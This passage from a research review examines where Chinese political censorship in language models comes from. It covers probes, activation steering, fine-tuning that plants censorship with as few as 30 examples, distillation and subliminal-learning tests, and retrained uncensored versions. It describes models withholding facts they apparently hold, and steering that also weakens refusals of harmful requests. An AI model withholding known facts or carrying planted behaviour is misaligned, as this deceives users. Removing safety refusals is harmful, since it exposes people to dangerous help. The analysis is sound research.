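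A model could pass these tests without knowing the facts, by recognising the style of official statements and treating it as unreliable. The researchers also made the tests easier by leaving out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. A harder test would include true statements in the style of a government spokesman and false ones in the style of an encyclopedia.

### Recognising a subject and acting on it

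Three Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study could correctly label political requests that they usually refused. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* proposes a general explanation for such gaps. It divides a model's behaviour into recognising a subject ("detection"), choosing how to respond ("routing") and writing the response. On this account, post-training mostly changes routing.

The study paired 32 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects with Western parallels of the same structure, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored its answer to the Chinese prompt but not to the Western one. Gemini 3.1 Flash, a Western model included for comparison, answered all 64 prompts neutrally.

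"At least one" is an easy threshold to meet because the count draws on 20 models, many of them Chinese. If ten Chinese models each had a 5 percent chance of doing this by accident on a given pair, at least one would do so on about 40 percent of pairs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The count of 29 is well above that, but it doesn't show how often any particular model treats the two versions differently.

A larger screen in the same study compared how often models censored Chinese prompts and their parallels. Only four of the 38 models with usable results censored the Chinese prompts more than 20 percentage points more often. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both had gaps of 74 points, Amazon's Nova had a gap of 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan had a gap of 21. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a gap of 9 points, and MiniMax's model had none. The study suggests that Chinese political content in Nova's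 training data might explain its result. That would be a rare case of training data causing refusals, but nobody has tested this explanation.

#### What the probes detected

The study then trained probes to tell sensitive prompts from control prompts. They were 100 percent accurate on all nine open-weight models, but so were probes that separated food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Each prompt gives a probe thousands of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B), and there were only 48 prompts, so the probe can always find a combination of numbers that fits the labels.

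A fairer test trains the probe on five sensitive subjects and tries it on a sixth. Across eight models, the probe scored between 93.8 and 100 percent at each model's best layer, compared with about 50 percent when the labels were shuffled. It scored 99.0 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so a model doesn't need Chinese censorship training to recognise these subjects.

In a human review of 128 answers to Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda 94 percent of the time and accurate answers 3 percent. GLM-4-9B, from Zhipu, was accurate 88 percent of the time and never gave propaganda. Phi-4-mini evaded 59 percent of the questions. The probes did about as well on all of these models, so recognising a subject doesn't determine how a model answers.

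The probes can't establish the study's further claim that the models have the knowledge and a learned policy about expressing it. A model can recognise that a question is about Tiananmen without knowing what happened there. Some of the probes may not even have detected political sensitivity. If the control prompts were mostly about other countries, a probe could succeed by detecting that a prompt was about China.

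#### Knowledge in one language, refusal in another

The results for GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, are better evidence of withholding. The model answered all 32 English prompts accurately and in detail, including the most provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused three or four of 16 prompts (the paper gives both figures), on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. It had discussed these subjects in English, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the refusals.

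Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also refused none of the English prompts and three or four of the Chinese ones, although Microsoft has no reason to enforce the Party's rules. Refusing only in Chinese is therefore not by itself evidence of political training. Better evidence is that the Chinese models refuse even mildly worded questions.

The study uses Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as its example of recognition without censorship, because probes detected the subjects and the model refused none of the English prompts. But the study measured only refusals for Yi, so the model may still repeat the official account.

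The study also tested whether suppressing the part of each model's activations that separates sensitive prompts from the controls would recover the facts. Across three of the four models, accurate answers rose only from 15 of 32 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. This is a small change, given that the method removes censorship and produces accurate answers in all three models according to the study's summary. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, wrote about other events, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor in one case. Only 1 percent of its answers were accurate, so this experiment doesn't show that Qwen3-8B was withholding the facts.

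*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up to that study, shows how narrow the refusals can be. Qwen3-8B refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of 112 on 14 other sensitive subjects. Frank also looked for the components that turn recognition into refusal and found an attention head, one of 1,152 such small units in the model, that seems to help start the process. Swapping that head's activity between a sensitive prompt and a harmless one closed only about 1 percent of the measured gap between them, so the refusals must also depend on many other components.

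### Political refusals and safety refusals

Whether political refusals are just general caution also depends on what happens inside the model. If the same mechanism produces both, weakening one should weaken the other.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared two directions in each model's activations. The political direction, p, is the average difference between the activations for sensitive and control prompts, and the safety direction, s, is the average difference for harmful and harmless ones. Their similarity is:

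cos(p, s) = (p · s) / (‖p‖ × ‖s‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In four of five models, including Qwen3-8B and one of DeepSeek's, the values were close to 0 at nearly every depth measured. The value for GLM-4-9B reached 0.93 in its early layers but fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts.

Low similarity between the political and safety directions shows that the models represent politics and danger differently, but not that the two lead to refusal in different ways. According to one part of the study, suppressing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removes political censorship even though the two directions are unrelated, which would mean that the routes to refusal overlap. Another part reports that 35 percent of the answers were still refusals after the same kind of intervention, so this remains unsettled.

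The most direct evidence comes from García-Ferrero and colleagues, who adjusted the activations of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. This reduced its refusals of sensitive prompts about Chinese politics from 92 percent to about 24 percent, while it still refused 99 percent of harmful requests. General caution therefore can't account for most of this model's political refusals. If it did, reducing them so much should also have made the model more willing to help with fraud or violence.

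In two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, however, the same approach also cut refusals of harmful requests, from 98 to 78 percent in one and from 99 to 55 percent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that small models represent all kinds of refusal in similar ways. The large model's 99 percent is also the best of its eight results. In the other seven, its refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81 and 92 percent.

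The refusals that the researchers reduced may not be specific to China either. When they pushed the large model in the opposite direction, its refusal rate on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, rose from 25 percent to nearly 50, with little effect on ordinary prompts. They may therefore have partly adjusted a general caution about politics, which an American company could also train into its models. García-Ferrero and colleagues also counted answers that follow the state's line as refusals, so their figures combine two behaviours that may have different causes.

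### Two accounts in one model

Training data can affect a model's answers in two ways. Text may be missing, so the model never learns a fact, or slanted, so the model learns the fact along with a more common official version. Tests of hidden knowledge can rule out missing text as the explanation, but not slanted text.

In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on scripted news reversed the model's answer on whether China is an autocracy. That training probably didn't erase what the model had learned earlier, so an elicitation test might well recover the original answer. A researcher who didn't know the model's history could then conclude that its developer had trained it to withhold that answer, although only its training text had changed.

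Chinese base checkpoints may hold two accounts in the same way. Sanchez found that the Qwen3-8B base checkpoint, which has had no post-training, often failed to prefer the true statement. He then trained a small add-on to the model on 15 of his 31 facts, and the model ranked all 15 correctly. It ranked the other 16 correctly only 11 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the size of the model and the design of the add-on. Training on facts can teach them to a model, so the perfect score on the first 15 is not evidence that the model already knew them. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem because their examples were about unrelated subjects.

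Casademunt and colleagues also saw the frontier models give both accounts at once. In some answers, the models made up further examples of questions that a Chinese system would answer falsely, and added more accurate answers. The models have apparently learned which subjects are censored and what each side says about them. They could have learned this from the many English articles about Chinese censorship, without any company setting out to teach it.

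The earlier distinction between refusals and official answers therefore still holds. GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese most likely came from post-training, but a model that gives the official version of something it can also describe accurately may still be doing so because its training data was slanted.

#### Who taught the model to withhold

Evidence that post-training taught a model to withhold a fact doesn't show who wanted that, since annotators' preferences or distillation from another company's model could have the same effect as a deliberate rule. Distillation doesn't always pass on all of the censorship, and how much it passes on may depend on the model a company starts from. Casademunt and colleagues found that a distilled version of R1 built on Meta's Llama gave false answers much less often than R1 itself, possibly because Llama wasn't censored to begin with.

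Finding a specifically political feature inside a model doesn't answer the question either. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tested whether the feature it had linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party reflected a general tendency toward propaganda. When the researchers strengthened it on prompts about controversies in other countries, the model started talking about the Communist Party every time, so the feature seems specific to China. But the study also found a feature for American exceptionalism that behaved similarly, even though no American regulator requires companies to train for that.

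Asking both R1 and its published base checkpoint the 90 questions would help identify the source of R1's false answers. If the base checkpoint usually gave the accurate account in English and R1 usually gave the official one, post-training would be responsible for the change. If the base checkpoint already favoured the official account, those answers could come from R1's pretraining data, no matter how much of the truth the researchers elicited from R1.

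## Fine-tuning experiments that add or remove censorship

Even if R1's base checkpoint answered those 90 questions truthfully, nobody outside DeepSeek would know which post-training examples changed the answers. Researchers avoid this problem by running a controlled fine-tune themselves. They choose the starting model, the examples and how many to add, then train a second copy in the same way without those examples. The difference between the two copies is the effect of the examples.

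Knowing the cause also lets researchers test their other methods. Haselhorst and colleagues planted known behaviours in models to measure how strongly activation matching responds to them.

### Six copies of one model

An experiment that separates the main causes would start with six copies of one base checkpoint trained on little Chinese text. Three copies would continue pretraining on Chinese state media, and the other three on the same amount of Chinese text from independent newspapers, so that all six have equal exposure to the language. All six would then go through the same ordinary instruction tuning.

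In the last step, one copy in each group of three learns to refuse political questions about China. Another trains on the same number of refusals, but of non-political requests, such as help with fraud. The third gets no refusal training. The table shows invented refusal rates, in percent, on a set of questions about Chinese politics.

| Extra Chinese text | No refusal examples | Non-political refusals | Political refusals |
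|---|---|---|---|
| Independent newspapers | A: 3 | B: 14 | C: 70 |
| State media | D: 4 | E: 17 | F: 82 |

Four subtractions answer most of what researchers want to know:

- D − A = 1 point is the effect of state text by itself, which is part of the corpus effect.
- B − A = 11 points is general caution, since copy B learned nothing about politics.
- C − B = 56 points is the effect of making the refusals political.
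- (F − E) − (C − B) = 65 − 56 = 9 points is the extra effect that political refusals have on a model that has read state media.

Without copy B, a researcher would subtract A's refusal rate from C's and credit the whole 67-point difference to political training. But training on any set of refusals can make a model more cautious. The 9-point figure matters because the effects of state text and political training may not simply add together. If it were 50, state text would barely raise refusals by itself but would make political training far more effective, and there would be no single way to divide the refusals between the two causes.

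Researchers would have to count refusals separately from answers that follow the official account, because the two could show different patterns. Extra training on state news, for example, made Llama 2's answers much more favourable to Beijing without any refusal examples. Researchers would also need to ask about other countries, in case copy C had learned to avoid political questions about any country.

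Two models trained on identical data can still turn out differently because of random choices during training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a study of how hidden traits pass between models, trained three control models for each setting, each with its own random seed. Doing the same here would require 18 models, which is a lot of work but feasible if the models are small.

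### Thirty answers about Taiwan

An experiment by Naseh and colleagues covers part of this design. They started with Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a set of 1,000 worked examples that other researchers had used to improve a model's reasoning. They left one copy of the set unchanged and added 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan, with R1's censored answers, to the other copies. They fine-tuned Qwen on each version, then asked it 200 other Taiwan questions that R1 censors. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was censored.

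With 30 examples, about 3 percent of the training set, the model censored 191 of the 200 answers. It lost little ability, solving 81.2 percent of a 500-problem mathematics test compared with 84.6 percent for the copy trained without Taiwan examples. On a hard science test, it did slightly better than that copy.

The type of answer used in training also mattered. Training on ten of R1's usual stock paragraphs produced censorship in 82 percent of the test answers. When Naseh and colleagues replaced those paragraphs with one fixed refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5 percent. They suggest that a model memorizes a repeated sentence more easily. The six-copy experiment should therefore use the same refusal sentence for political and non-political requests, or the C − B comparison would partly measure how easy the wording is to memorize.

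The effect spread beyond Taiwan to other Chinese political subjects. As the number of injected examples rose, the model also more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out any reasoning, as R1 does when it censors, though those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

The experiment has clear controls for dose, but it lacks the comparisons needed to separate the causes. Alibaba had already post-trained the starting model, so the 30 examples may have revived behavior from that earlier training. Repeating the experiment on Llama would test this. The experiment also had no group trained on state text and none trained on non-political refusals.

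The training set also consisted almost entirely of problems to solve, apart from a few questions about Taiwan that got a stock reply. Several rules fit that data equally well. The model could have learned to give the reply to questions about Taiwan, to questions about politics, or to anything that isn't a problem to solve. The test questions covered Taiwan, other subjects that R1 censors, and science, so the results can't rule out the broadest rule. Including ordinary questions with normal answers in both training and testing, such as thirty about Belgium, would have helped distinguish between these rules.

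### R1's own students

The Taiwan experiment is a small case of distillation, with R1 as the "teacher" and Qwen as the "student". DeepSeek did this on a large scale, using about 800,000 samples to train six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Each model censored 0.15 to 0.30 percent of them, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts.

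R1's censorship therefore hardly passed to the six distilled models that DeepSeek released. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* claims that it does pass to distilled models, which fits the Taiwan experiment but not these six. Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored samples slipped into DeepSeek's distillation data, but they didn't have the data to check.

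The counts probably miss some slanted answers, because they cover only refusals and template-like replies. A student model that reasoned at length and came close to the official account in its own words could be counted as uncensored. But narrow scoring doesn't fully explain the low counts, because Casademunt and colleagues found a drop in false answers in a Llama-based student.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama student censored 0.15 percent of the prompts and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student 0.30 percent. The difference is about 15 prompts and the models differ in size, so these results can't confirm the suggestion that the Llama student censors less because Llama itself wasn't censored.

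The Taiwan experiment and DeepSeek's distilled models differ in how much censorship survived distillation, most likely because of their training data. Naseh and colleagues deliberately included censored answers, while DeepSeek presumably wanted to pass on reasoning skill and had no need to include questions about Taiwan. It is also unclear whether the number of censored examples or their share of the data matters, because the Taiwan experiment raised both together. Thirty examples are 3 percent of a set of 1,030 but less than 0.004 percent of a set of 800,000.

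### A finance model taught by DeepSeek

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether training data with no political content can transfer censorship from one model to another. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher to make GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, better at financial calculations such as option pricing.

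To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, one on a Chinese subject and one on a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four AI judges from different companies scored how fully and accurately each answer dealt with the facts, from 0 to 100. Their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores (r = 0.948). CTGT ran the weights itself after a hosting service blocked some prompts. For each model:

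avoidance = 100 − average score

gap = avoidance on Chinese subjects − avoidance on comparable subjects

As with other matched prompts, the subtraction removes general caution, provided the paired subjects really are equally sensitive. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a vendor's blog post, reproduces the results:

| Model | Avoidance, Chinese subjects | Avoidance, comparable subjects | Gap |
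|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before distillation | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

DeepSeek's gap did not appear in its student. According to cgorlla, every student stayed within one point of its starting model, but this table shows a change from +0.43 to −1.39. The mismatch hardly affects the conclusion, since the student moved slightly away from DeepSeek's pattern.

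The model trained on its own outputs is a good control. If both students had changed, the cause would have been the training procedure, not DeepSeek. Few of the distillation studies that politicians and journalists cite include such a control.

#### How little of DeepSeek reached the student

The procedure gave DeepSeek very little influence. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, CTGT's system found the step where the reasoning went wrong and inserted a short hint, like "discount this cash flow", written by either DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS continued from there, and CTGT trained it on about the next 100 tokens of its own continuation. So in this part of the training, GPT-OSS wrote most of the text it learned from.

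There were 176 such examples, or about 17,600 tokens. Several Hacker News commenters objected that nobody should expect political evasion to transfer through a few hundred finance problems. cgorlla answered that companies normally use distillation this way, to improve a model at one narrow task, and that customers worry about exactly this case. Both points seem right to me. The study is useful to a bank that wants a better model for pricing options, but it provides little evidence about a startup that copies complete DeepSeek conversations on every subject.

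The news site Semafor was the first to report the study, on 29 July 2026. It noted that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't show why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds distilled models for financial firms. Gorlla told Semafor that such firms have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones, partly for fear of inherited censorship. A reassuring result could therefore bring in customers. However, CTGT says the models it sells don't use Chinese models, and it has published its prompts and scoring code so that others can repeat the test.

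### The August reports that censorship does carry over

Two weeks later, the Swedish business site Realtid reported nearly the opposite. In *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, Staunstrup (2026) wrote that new research had found a model trained only on a Chinese AI's answers can inherit Beijing's censorship. That claim links to Semafor's article about CTGT, the only new research Staunstrup cites.

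Semafor had explained that CTGT's model would, in theory, inherit some censorship from DeepSeek. Staunstrup's article mistakenly reports this expectation as a finding and adds that the censorship did not always carry over completely, although CTGT had reported no transfer. The article's other evidence is older and concerns different mechanisms. It includes complaints from 2023 and 2024 that Google's Gemini gave no answer or repeated the official line when asked about Xinjiang in Mandarin, which experts linked to training data.

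Osmonbekov's Fortune article appeared on the same day, 13 August, and also described Chinese censorship affecting American models. It reported on the experiment in which Llama 2 was trained on state-written news, so it concerns training text, not distillation. Neither article therefore contradicts CTGT's result. The evidence was about models trained on state media, but a reader of both articles could easily conclude that researchers had shown American models inheriting censorship from Chinese ones.

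There is a real difference between the Taiwan experiment and CTGT's, but it isn't a disagreement, because the training data, the subjects and the student all changed at once:

| Distillation | Censored examples in the data | Student | Censorship in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan experiment, Naseh and colleagues | 30 of 1,030 | Qwen, already post-trained in China | 95.5% of Taiwan questions |
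| DeepSeek's six released students | Not published, probably few | Qwen and Llama | 0.15–0.30% of prompts |
| CTGT | None | American | No gap |

The training data is the most likely explanation for the whole pattern, but the table can't prove it. To separate the effect of the data from that of the student model, researchers would have to train both Qwen and GPT-OSS on each dataset, the one with Taiwan examples and the one with only finance examples.

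### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can pass on traits through data that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning, so CTGT's question wasn't as odd as some commenters thought. In the original experiments, as Penligent summarizes them, a teacher model prompted to like a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. This happened reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely related ones. It may also depend on the training method, since Penligent cites a 2026 paper in which the effect disappeared when researchers retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on.

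Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS don't share them, so the theory predicted CTGT's null result. Gorlla made the same point and plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen next. That wouldn't settle the matter either, because DeepSeek's model and Qwen also have different weights. A better test would use R1 as the teacher and DeepSeek's own published base checkpoint as the student, with only mathematics in the training data.

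Two October 2026 studies offer controls for such a test. One, *Imprinting*, examines whether a teacher model passes its attitude to harmful requests to a student through ordinary science and mathematics answers. The researchers gave the same pool of 16,364 questions to three teachers: a base model, one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids them. They kept a question only if every version of the teacher, including a further control, answered it correctly at least once. The three students learned from correct answers to identical questions, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. According to the study's subtitle, distillation can shift a student's behaviour. The same design would test Chinese censorship if the harm-avoiding teacher were replaced with one that censors politics.

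*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used a control teacher with the same base model and the same kind of fine-tuning as the main teacher, but trained it on documents unrelated to the trait. Everything else stayed the same, including the student and the prompts. In a censorship test, the control teacher would be a model fine-tuned on harmless question-and-answer pairs. If its students also became evasive about China, the censored examples couldn't be the reason.

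### Models built abroad on Chinese weights

Many companies outside China build directly on Chinese model weights rather than using distillation, so their models inherit all the effects of the Chinese developer's training. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Semafor.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 open models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek and released in Japan by July 2025. They tested four of the Qwen-based models, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to check compliance with China's content rules. They identified refusals and reservations by searching the answers for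 phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI assistant".

The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese derivatives on an average of 11.7 percent and the Llama models on 5.8 percent. The four derivatives' individual rates were 0, 0, 11 and 35.7 percent. All four had been further pretrained on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain why two seem to have lost the behaviour and two kept some of it.

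One possible reason is that the models may have started from different checkpoints. A company that starts from Qwen's chat checkpoint inherits Alibaba's post-training, while one that starts from the base checkpoint avoids it. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models they tested, so readers can't check this from the paper. If it is true, the four models would be a natural experiment on the effect of Alibaba's post-training.

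The two zeros could also mean less than they seem. The first version of Llama, which has no chat training, scored 0 and 0.3 percent in its two sizes, and its answers often weren't really relevant. A derivative that behaves like a text predictor would also score zero, because text predictors don't usually apologize.

Many of the questions would also worry any safety team, such as one about how to use emotional manipulation on social media to distort history and attack the Communist Party. Llama 2 13B refused or hedged on 21.3 percent of the set. Only two of the Japanese models refused any questions, and one of them had a lower rate than Llama 2 13B.

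The text of the answers is better evidence of inheritance than the counts. When asked about movements in Taiwan, one Japanese company's model answered that separatist activity violates China's constitution and that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Another described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. A Japanese company is unlikely to train its model to give such answers, so they very probably came from Qwen. A derivative inherits the effects of both Qwen's post-training and the Chinese text in its pretraining corpus, so either could be the source.

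Government-backed projects in Japan have registered some of these models as "domestic base models", a label Ito and Takaguchi advise treating with caution. The label also helps the companies involved market their models, and they have little reason to advertise a Chinese foundation or to look hard for what remains of it.

### Versions retrained to answer

Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned R1 to answer political questions and released the result as R1-1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and built a multilingual training set of 40,000 prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues sent R1-1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found no refusals or template answers.

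Fine-tuning on forty thousand examples can overwrite a behavior whatever its source, including a slant that a model picked up from state media in pretraining. Removing censorship this way therefore doesn't show that earlier fine-tuning caused it. Researchers also can't infer what R1 knew beforehand from the retrained model's answers, because the examples may have taught the model new facts as well as making it more willing to answer.

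R1 normally skips its reasoning on censored subjects, but when Naseh and colleagues got it to start reasoning, it fully answered 97.9 percent of the prompts without any retraining. On a sample of 600, two OpenAI models then compared these answers with those of R1-1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate 58 percent of the time, and o3 did so 62.5 percent of the time. In one case R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

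So the original model already had much of the information, and retraining may have made its answers bolder without making them more accurate. The judges only picked the better of two answers, though, so their preferences don't show how many errors either model made. Both judges are also OpenAI models, as is o3-mini-high, which was used to select the prompts.

Researchers can also remove the behaviour without fine-tuning. Lin describes work that edits or compresses R1's weights to remove the parameters most closely linked to censorship. The resulting models reportedly answer political questions and keep most of their scores on standard tests. These methods locate the behaviour in the finished weights but don't show what kind of training created it.

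The people who publish such results usually have a commercial interest in them. Perplexity wanted a capable free model that it could present as unbiased. Nous Research and Hirundo reported propaganda and evasions in Qwen while promoting their own remedies. All three benefit from finding a lot of censorship in the original model and none in the new version, whereas CTGT benefits if censorship doesn't spread. These interests don't make their numbers wrong, but independent researchers have checked few of them. Naseh and colleagues checked R1-1776 and confirmed that it was uncensored, but cast doubt on its accuracy.

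### What "can" proves about "did"

Most of these experiments aim to explain the models that companies actually released, and the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A researcher adds certain examples to a model, and it starts to censor.
2. A company's released model censors in a similar way.
3. So the company trained its model on examples like those.

Reproducing a model's censorship through fine-tuning doesn't show that its developers used the same kind of training, unless other kinds would have produced different behavior.

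The strength of the inference depends on how much more likely the behaviour is under one cause than under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(behaviour | political training) / P(behaviour | state text only)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six-copy experiment found refusals in 70 percent of cases after political training and 5 percent after training on state text alone. A refusal would then multiply the odds of political training by 14, so someone who started out thinking the two causes equally likely would end up about 93 percent sure of political training. If the models repeated the official account in 80 and 60 percent of cases, seeing it would raise the odds by only a third, and the same person would be about 57 percent sure. The experiment could therefore explain a model's refusals fairly well but its propaganda hardly at all.

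The Taiwan experiment provides only the numerator of such a fraction, for one subject in one small model, and the Llama 2 experiment provides part of the denominator, for favourable tone in a different model. Dividing one by the other would be meaningless, so one team needs to run all six copies from the same starting point. Even then, the result would compare only the causes the team included, and testing annotators' preferences and accidental distillation would require additional copies.

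The Taiwan result weakens the possible objection that censorship training would take too much work to be a plausible explanation. Thirty examples changed a small Qwen model's behavior on one subject, and Chinese regulators reportedly expect companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. The comparison is loose because R1 is nearly a hundred times larger than the Qwen model and went through much more training of other kinds. It also can't show whether DeepSeek trained R1 on such prompts or only tested it with them.

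#### Matching the details

Researchers could learn more by comparing where and how refusals appear, because these details may differ even between causes that produce the same refusal rate. R1's censorship is distinctive in that the model skips its reasoning and writes a stock paragraph in 97.3 percent of its censored answers to the 10,030 prompts. Lin notes that R1 may also stop reasoning partway through a mixed prompt, once a sensitive sub-question comes up.

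R1's censorship also varied by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. Yet they saw no censorship when they translated 1,965 articles deleted by Chinese censors into English and asked R1 to summarize or translate them. They also saw none with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

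This combination looks like the result of training on direct questions, probably in Chinese and English, that spread unevenly to other languages. A filter that reacted to topics would presumably have reacted to the articles too. State text in the training data seems unlikely to explain the skipped reasoning step by itself, since web pages don't contain one. These are guesses until someone fine-tunes a model on political questions in two languages and checks whether the same pattern appears in Korean, Farsi and summaries.

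The Taiwan student can't serve as that check. It skipped its reasoning like R1, but Naseh and colleagues had trained it on R1's answers, so the resemblance was expected. A fair test would use refusals that people had written from the published Chinese rules, without copying any Chinese model. If a model trained on those also skipped its reasoning on sensitive subjects, the match with R1 would be informative.

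The six copies could also test the methods that researchers use on commercial models. One team would train the copies and give them, unlabeled, to a second team. The second team would use only the usual comparisons, between Chinese and English prompts, questions about China and other countries, and base and chat checkpoints, to try to infer how each copy was trained. If it couldn't tell the copy trained on state media from the copy trained on political refusals, researchers would have little reason to trust the same comparisons on Qwen or R1.
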